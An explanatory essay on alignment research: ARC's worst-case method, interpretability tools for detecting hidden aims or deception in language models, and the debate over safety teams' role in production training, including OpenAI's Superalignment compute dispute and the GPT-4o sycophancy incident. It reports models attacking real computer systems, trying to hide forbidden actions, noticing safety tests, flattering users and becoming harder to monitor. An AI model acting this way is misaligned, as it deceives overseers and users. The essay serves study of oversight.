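ARC's game rules out any strategy that fails in a single coherent case, however improbable. Engineers rarely hold a method to this standard, and a strategy that fails it might still work on every model anyone builds. The blog Astral Codex Ten warned readers that many of ARC's objections would seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and noted that ARC admitted this. The experiments with Alice and Bob partly support this criticism, because simple probes recovered most of the gap even though nobody had refuted the counterexamples.

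Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for studying the problem on paper. A method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop another. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and they can study failures that current models are too weak to show. Even if every strategy fails, experimenters can use the counterexamples to decide what to look for.

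The first answer is stronger now than in 2021 because AI has advanced so quickly. The second has held up less well. Rejecting strategies quickly is useful only if it leads to a better one. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the overall outlook. ARC still has no worst-case solution, and he now gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

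His argument for the research has also become more modest. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC as a backup plan for that case. He accepts that a takeover could happen because people failed to apply existing methods well enough, even if those methods would have worked, and calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. By his estimate, ARC's work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk to 19.6%. He now thinks that most alignment research should aim at a scientific understanding of how models learn and generalize, and a smaller share at fundamentally new methods.

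## Mechanistic interpretability as a check on training

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behavior by identifying the features and computations inside it. Alignment researchers want these explanations because models with different aims can behave identically in training. If two such models would act differently elsewhere, their weights must differ, so researchers who could interpret the weights could check the results of training without relying on the models' outputs.

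In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) compares looking for deceit in a model's behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be useful, but nobody would rely on them. He adds that the lack of a better method has kept the argument about deception theoretical, so some people find it completely convincing and others "laughably unconvincing".

A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong without being deceptive. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. It had probably learned how people explain addition separately from how to add.

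An explanation can serve as a check on training only if it is true of the network and covers enough of it for a clean result to be informative. If a tool missed two-thirds of hidden aims and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of a hidden aim only from 20% to about 14%.

### From image models to transformers

Chris Olah worked on interpretability at Google before he moved to OpenAI, where he led the Clarity team. The team studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (2020), the first of the team's Circuits papers, proposed that networks consist of features and circuits. A feature is a property the network detects, such as a wheel. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a neuron that detects cars responds to windows in the upper part of an area and wheels in the lower part, so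 the weights roughly describe a car.

The team could test some of its explanations rigorously. Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how the network detects curves, then wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand. The handwritten detectors responded much like the ones the network had learned. Olah also thought that the same features and circuits formed in networks with different designs and training data. If so, researchers would not have to start again with every new model.

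Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders, including Olah, made interpretability central to the company and began applying it to language models. The Clarity team split up. Shan Carter, a co-author of the Circuits papers, later worked with Olah at Anthropic, while Cammarata and Gabriel Goh stayed at OpenAI. In 2023 Cammarata started a project there that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

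Some of the developers of RLHF turned to interpretability, but years after the split. Daniel Ziegler and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF for language models, co-wrote an interpretability paper at Anthropic in 2026. Wu and William Saunders, the first authors on OpenAI's studies of book summaries and critiques respectively, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen organizations.

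Anthropic published its first papers on transformers in December 2021. In a transformer, components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers began with tiny models that had nothing but attention heads, in at most two layers, and found a mechanism they called an induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada", and each word is a single token:

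1. In the first layer, a head records at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada".
2. In the second layer, at the repeated "Ada", an induction head looks for a position that follows an earlier "Ada" and finds "Lovelace".
3. The head copies what it finds, which makes "Lovelace" a more likely next token.

A model with one layer cannot form induction heads, because their second step searches a record made in the first. In March 2022 Anthropic's researchers proposed that these heads are the main reason language models can learn from examples in a prompt. The heads appeared abruptly, early in training, just as this ability improved sharply. In small attention-only models, removing the heads showed that they caused much of the improvement. For larger models the evidence was mostly a correlation, so the mechanism is better established than its importance in the models people use.

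### Superposition

Induction heads were unusually easy to interpret. Most neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated words and concepts, and the Clarity team had already seen something similar in InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and these directions overlap.

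*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small networks storing more features than they have dimensions. In one case, a network with only two dimensions stored five features, spaced evenly around a circle like the corners of a pentagon, so that neighboring features were 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far its activations point in that feature's direction. If one feature is active with strength 1, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbors are cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the readings for the other two are cos 144°, or about −0.81.

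| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network can clean up the readings by subtracting 0.31 from each and setting any negative result to zero, which leaves only feature 1. This fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, because it leaves only feature 2, which is inactive.

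Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active. If each of the five features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.1% of inputs, compared with 47% if each is active on 30%. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a language model could store many more features than it has neurons.

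This made it harder to check a model's aims. A feature for deception might be spread across hundreds of neurons that each also respond to other things, so researchers examining neurons one by one could easily miss it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the features they missed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, it computes

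f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active features. The training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

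Suppose one feature with strength 3 reconstructs some activations with an error of 0.5, while three features with a total strength of 4 reduce the error to 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the losses are 0.8 and 0.5, so training favors three features. With λ at 0.5, the losses are 2.0 and 2.1, so training favors one feature.

The penalty also lowers the estimated strength of the features that remain active. If a feature's true strength is 3 and nothing else is active, the loss for an estimate f is (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ at 1, the estimate is 2.5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reduces this bias by detecting which features are active separately from estimating their strength, and applying the penalty only to the detection step.

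In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A rater scored how clearly each neuron or feature could be explained, from 0 to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. It found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code and deception, and some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Strengthening a feature also changed the model's behavior. When Anthropic strengthened the bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

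Researchers had still not found features for much of the model. Amodei counts more than 30 million features and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That count overstates the number in use, because about 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

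Researchers can measure the loss by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and letting the model continue. In a 2024 paper that Goh and Wu co-wrote, OpenAI did this with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth as much compute. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that existing autoencoders usually do at least that much damage, even at a single layer, and that the damage is sometimes equivalent to losing 99% of the model's training compute. He thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. In the discussion that followed, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed but warned that converting prediction errors into compute is difficult.

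These averages may also be a poor guide to safety. An autoencoder could leave out an aim that affects a model's behavior once in a million conversations and still score well, because the omission would add almost nothing to the reconstruction error on ordinary text.

### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features without explaining how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method Anthropic developed to connect them:

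1. Researchers train substitutes for part of each layer. A substitute tries to produce the same output as the original neurons, but it works through sparse features.
2. They run a single prompt and record which features become active.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's answer.
4. They remove minor contributions and draw the rest as a network, called an attribution graph.
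5. They suppress or replace features in the original model to test whether the graph is right.

In a companion paper, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer in this way.

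Another graph showed that when the model was writing rhyming verse and the first line ended in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before beginning the second line, and then wrote towards that word. The researchers had expected it to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme at the end of the line.

The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute models, running alone, predicted the same next token as the original model about half the time, so each graph includes error terms for whatever they failed to reproduce. The graphs also did not explain why attention heads attended to particular tokens, a gap that Anthropic began to fill in July 2025. Understanding the graph for a prompt of even a few dozen words took a person several hours. Attribution graphs can show convincingly how a model produced a particular output,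 but that is not enough to check training, which requires support for claims about what the model will not do.

### Amodei's deadline and DeepMind's negative results

Amodei published his essay a month after the first attribution graphs, which had made him optimistic. He wanted interpretability to work like a medical scan that could reliably find lies, attempts to gain power and other flaws in a model, and he was willing to bet strongly that it would do so within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

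Google DeepMind's interpretability team had just obtained a more discouraging result when it tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler and need less compute, so the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

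Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the features might help more when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the kind of text changed between training and testing. Autoencoders occasionally outperformed ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team admits that they wanted the autoencoders to do well, and that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

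These results are good evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something a developer can already describe and label, but weaker evidence against using them for discovery. A probe for harmful intent requires examples of harmful intent, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a feature nobody had thought to look for. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) at Anthropic still call autoencoders a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates*, and have extended them to whole turns of a conversation. But discovery is harder to score than detection, and a researcher reading through thousands of features can easily come up with an explanation that seems to fit.

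Nanda once hoped for a complete understanding of what models are thinking, but he now considers the most ambitious version of that hope probably dead, according to Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He does not see a way to understand models both deeply and reliably. He told Wiblin that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring, and that safety would need a portfolio of methods.

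In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favor of problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. They want researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for such a problem, and to try prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before inventing more complicated methods. They still accept curiosity-driven research, provided it has a time limit and ends with a measurable test.

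Defenders of basic research can object that the uses of a major discovery are hard to predict. Newton could not have listed what people would do with mechanics, and a physicist limited to short projects with measurable results might never have developed it. This is a fair reason not to let proxy tasks decide everything, but it is a weaker argument for any particular research program, because supporters of programs that failed could have made it too. The pragmatic approach also has a problem when the aim is to check for deception. A simple method may do best on every task researchers can score today, but in the cases that matter most, nobody has the right answer to score against.

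### Whether networks were tangled in the first place

Cammarata, who is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, agrees that sparse autoencoders were a detour but thinks full understanding is closer than almost anyone believed. He thinks the Clarity team misread its own evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the pattern.

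He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, without changing its size or its data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer before, but after retraining he found that 99–100% of the neurons there were easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as every kind of car, instead of combining unrelated things. Larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

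In his account, neurons that seem to detect unrelated things start by detecting one thing and then extend to others connected to it. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might conclude that the network had combined unrelated things.

| Share of neuron responses in Qwen3-32B | Cammarata's finding |
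|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

The percentages count each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and Cammarata calls them preliminary. They depend on how many weak responses a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

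If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons, and the large reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders are no longer an obstacle. The contrast with the 1.7% that his own project found in 2023 is striking, though better tools and different models both contribute to it. The percentages don't establish that anyone can predict a model's behavior from descriptions of its neurons. They also don't contradict the experiments on toy models, which show that networks can use superposition but not how much real ones do. Sam Altman, who runs Cammarata's old employer, OpenAI, was particularly interested in his research during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026).

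### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's main new methods of 2026 produce words, which are much faster to read than graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the first of them. Kantamneni, by then at Anthropic, was one of the lead researchers, and Ziegler and Wu were co-authors. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations h into a description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, giving ĥ(z). Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that keep the error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² small.

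This resembles the reporter that the Alignment Research Center wanted for eliciting latent knowledge, except that human approval does not affect the score, so telling people what they already believe does not raise it. But a description can score well without being true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalizing them for drifting too far.

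The study's descriptions preserve 60–80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30–40% before reinforcement learning. They also contain invented details, such as a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more reliable, so the researchers look for repeated claims and then confirm them by other means.

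The researchers returned to the rhyme about the rabbit to test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, which shows that the description was connected to the plan but not that it was complete.

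*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a second tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The derivative measures how a small change in a middle layer's activations, h, alters the last layer's activations. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all later positions in each, so it reflects what the model is generally disposed to say rather than what fits one context. The model's own matrix W converts the last layer's activations into scores for words, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

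Anthropic's researchers used a lens that picks out some of a model's activations and shows them as words. They call these activations the J-space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with multi-step reasoning. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model had not mentioned suspecting a test.

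According to Anthropic's summary of the research, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. A model that planned a deception step by step would probably need the J-space, so the lens might reveal the plan, but a harmful habit learned as thoroughly as grammar might never appear there. The lens also detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

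### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic announced a change much like DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break networks into parts and fully explain how the parts produce behavior. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

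Nanda's team changed course largely because it was disappointed with its ambitious methods. Lindsey gives more weight to growing demand. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was thinking when it did so. Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less useful way to find out. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

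The case for looking inside models is therefore stronger than when Amodei wrote his essay, but the two best-known teams have both made full understanding a lower priority, and their present aims don't require it. An investigator who knows that a model attacked a server can look for the cause of that one action and test the explanation by changing the prompt or the activations. But certifying that a model has no hidden aim would require knowing what the remaining 20–40% of the variance contains and whether any of it matters.

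## What was lost and gained by leaving production training to others

Oversight and interpretability research can make a released model safer only if the people who train and release the model use the research. Those people control production post-training, the post-training that shapes the models a company releases, by choosing the reward, choosing the data and deciding on release.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, shows what each power involves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) were unusually open about whose preferences the model learned.

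| Power | What it determines | Who used it for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reward | Which outputs training favors | About 40 contractors, following the researchers' instructions |
| Choosing the data | Which requests the model learns from | Mainly customers, through the prompts they typed into an earlier version |
| Deciding on release | Which version people use, and when | OpenAI, which made it the default in its paid service in January 2022 |

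Small choices in training can have large effects. InstructGPT hedged too much and sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. They also warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

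### How RLHF passed to product teams

The InstructGPT paper describes the model as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, with Ryan Lowe and Leike as team leads, and lists Christiano among the main authors. So alignment researchers were still training OpenAI's products in 2022, which complicates Christiano's account that Lowe's work on products split off from the alignment team.

Alignment researchers had shown that RLHF was worth using. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Fine-tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called InstructGPT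 the first use of the company's alignment research in its product.

The larger handover came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Christiano credits ChatGPT to John Schulman's team. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan that the alignment team had two parts until then. "Practical alignment" worked on OpenAI's most capable models, especially GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet. ChatGPT's success created so much work on RLHF that practical alignment moved to many other teams, with probably more than 100 people. Scalable alignment became the basis of a new team, Superalignment, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

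The departures of 2020 and 2021 do not explain most of the handover of production training. The work outgrew the alignment team two years later, and Leike, who stayed, chose to focus on future models. He said the alignment team had never been the right place to turn a model into a polished product.

### The case for handing it over

A commenter on a forum post by Sam Marks, now a researcher at Anthropic, sketched the argument for leaving RLHF to others. In this argument, companies will use human feedback anyway because they want their products to behave as intended. Safety researchers worry that this won't be enough, so they should spend their limited time on the ways it could fail. The commenter was testing the idea and did not claim to believe it.

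Another participant, who was not an active researcher, agreed with it as a general rule but suggested two exceptions. RLHF might matter so much for alignment that it deserved attention even if many other people worked on it. Safety researchers might also try versions that product teams would not, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a reward model's error rate extremely low.

The small number of alignment researchers is a reason to favor specialization. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400 people. If all seven had joined a production effort of 100, that effort would have grown by 7%, and the team would have had nobody left to work on scalable alignment.

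It is less certain that companies would have done RLHF without safety researchers. Christiano argued that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would probably have used RLHF or something equally good. Oliver Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, so his example is weak evidence of what a purely commercial team would have done. Habryka wanted an example of RLHF at an organization with no connection to Christiano. There was none early on, because people from the same group at OpenAI led the work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

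However, this dispute is mainly about who would have developed RLHF. The case for handing it over requires only that companies would keep using it once someone had shown that it worked. More than 100 people at OpenAI were working on RLHF by 2023, which is strong evidence that companies would have kept using it.

Researchers also gain some freedom when they don't have to make a product. A method has an alignment tax if it makes a model more expensive or less capable. Ouyang and colleagues thought developers might not adopt a method with a high tax, and they reduced the drop in InstructGPT's scores on standard tests by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into its training. Leike wanted to build an AI system that would do alignment research inside OpenAI. It had to be useful and trustworthy, but it didn't have to be better than a competitor's chatbot, so his team could accept a much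 higher tax. For instance, the team could train a model on feedback about each step of its work, even if rewarding only the final result would have produced a more capable model.

### The case that it cost influence

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. People who run production training make decisions that affect safety.
2. Commercial pressure can lead them to make those decisions badly.
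3. Researchers outside production have little power to correct them.
4. Safety researchers with control would have decided better.

InstructGPT's hedging supports the claim that production decisions matter, since a line in the contractors' instructions may have changed how the model answered everyone. A decision about safety could affect every user's answers in the same way.

To show how commercial pressure might work, Leike imagined a company with a model that could earn a billion dollars a week. The model is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried. The company delays the release for a week, then another, at a cost of a billion dollars each time, and the experts' tests remain inconclusive. Leike's solution was to become much better at measuring alignment. Better measurements would help whoever decided on the release, but they would not give the worried experts any authority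 over the decision.

Outsiders also lack information. Ouyang and colleagues argued that training models for real customers gave them a feedback loop that theory and small experiments could not. Leike similarly said that one reason to do the research at OpenAI was that his team could find out whether its techniques helped to align GPT-5. But his example shows that researchers can learn from production without running it, if the product teams cooperate.

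Christiano has also argued that alignment researchers may never learn to turn ideas into working systems if they avoid every problem whose solution would make AI more useful. They could then fail to implement a good method when it matters.

The weakest premise is that safety researchers would have used control of production training better. InstructGPT usually followed a user's instructions even when this could cause harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They knew about the problem and left training it to refuse for later versions. InstructGPT was an early system, and they described its limits candidly, but it shows that a model built by an alignment team can still reach customers with a serious safety problem.

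### Superalignment's computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team tested whether researchers could have influence without running production training. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described the team's work as separate from OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. It set the goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

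The promise was hard to check. OpenAI made it to the whole problem of aligning superintelligence, and expected many teams to contribute, so it did not clearly promise all the computing power to Superalignment. It also did not specify how to spread the 20% over four years. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained this to the team. The source gave three possible interpretations:

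| Interpretation | Share of July 2023 compute in each of the first three years | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

The last row assumes that the four years add up to 20%. On that interpretation, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team almost nothing at first. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled every year, a yearly share equal to 5% of the 2023 amount would have been about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

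Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, by then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. When Murati took charge of research and products in December 2020, OpenAI said it was reorganizing to bring research, product and safety closer together.

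Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's support was never enough to prevent it, and the conflict with Altman cannot fully explain it.

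Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute (CNN, 2024). He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In a message to the remaining employees, he said he believed they could change the company's culture (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had existed for about ten months, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep up with each new model. Kahn reported that they planned to emphasize testing models in development much more than theoretical approaches to making future models safe.

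OpenAI's safety reorganization could have brought safety researchers closer to the models the company released. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered whether they would do better inside the main research organization than "cloistered" in their own team, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Reassigned researchers may have more contact with production, but they also have new managers and less freedom to choose their problems.

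Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some spoke despite fearing that they would lose their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The sources' accounts agree with Leike's public statement, so there is good evidence that the team was short of compute. It is harder to tell whether separation from production caused the shortage. A product team can justify its budget with customers and revenue, while Superalignment was asking for compute to study systems that did not exist. But the researchers might have faced the same refusals if they had also trained ChatGPT, because their experiments would still have competed with products for compute.

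The team completed some research, including experiments on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, but a source told Kahn that the team had to give up more ambitious ideas. Superalignment therefore had the freedom expected of a separate team, but not enough compute to make full use of it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please. It flattered users, supported their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

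OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave a fuller account, which involves all three powers over production training.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

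An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. Each new signal gets 15% of the total weight:

- With one new signal, the honest answer leads by 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.04.
- With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.30 × 0.3 − 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.02.

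A developer who tested the signals separately would approve both, and training would then favor flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

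This is better evidence than Superalignment that distance from production has drawbacks. Alignment researchers had warned for years that models would exploit human approval, and OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o itself, but the company had not turned that knowledge into a test that could block a release.

Yet OpenAI's account does not identify the people who chose the reward or their backgrounds, so it cannot establish that alignment researchers would have chosen differently. The testers who had doubts were already part of the release process, but they had no authority over the release, and the company overruled them. More safety researchers in the same position might also have been overruled.

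OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the metrics looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Rules like these could give safety researchers influence over production training without requiring them to run it.

### Anthropic and the missing comparison

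At Anthropic, alignment researchers stayed much more involved in production training. They trained its models with RLHF and constitutional AI, and Amodei, as chief executive, also had a large say in releases. People who had worked on alignment therefore held all three powers.

Anthropic's arrangement made it easier to put a new idea into a product, as constitutional AI shows. It did not prevent serious failures, since Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to sell its models too, so its researchers face some of the same commercial pressure as OpenAI's product teams.

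The contrast between the companies is not consistent either. *Sam Marks's Shortform* compares attempts to train models to report their own bad behavior. Researchers at OpenAI added this training to standard production environments. Marks's group at Anthropic used settings in which models had a reason to lie, including some where researchers had trained them to lie. The Anthropic group's training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five test settings.

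OpenAI's experiment was closer to a real product, but even before the training, its model did not deliberately leave things out of its confessions. The confessions improved, though Marks doubts that greater honesty was the reason. His group could measure a change in honesty more clearly because it had created lies to correct. Research outside production can therefore answer some questions better, but production work can show whether a method still works under ordinary training.

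Nobody has observed the same company, with the same models and competitors, both with and without alignment researchers in control of production, so the argument remains unsettled. Anthropic differs from OpenAI in its leaders, staff and customers, so any difference in their models could have other causes. The two OpenAI cases are also failures that became public. If a safety researcher had quietly persuaded a product team to change a reward, there might have been no resignation or public explanation to study.

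OpenAI's promise to let testers' concerns block a release would be easier to evaluate if the company published those concerns and its responses. Outsiders could then see how often it delayed or changed a model when safety staff objected but the metrics looked good.

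## The return of oversight research to model training after 2023

Oversight research returns to production training when one of its methods supplies the examples a released model imitates or the rewards it receives during training. An experiment that only resembles production training does not count. In its debate study, for example, Google DeepMind trained a model of the same class as one of its products, but for research.

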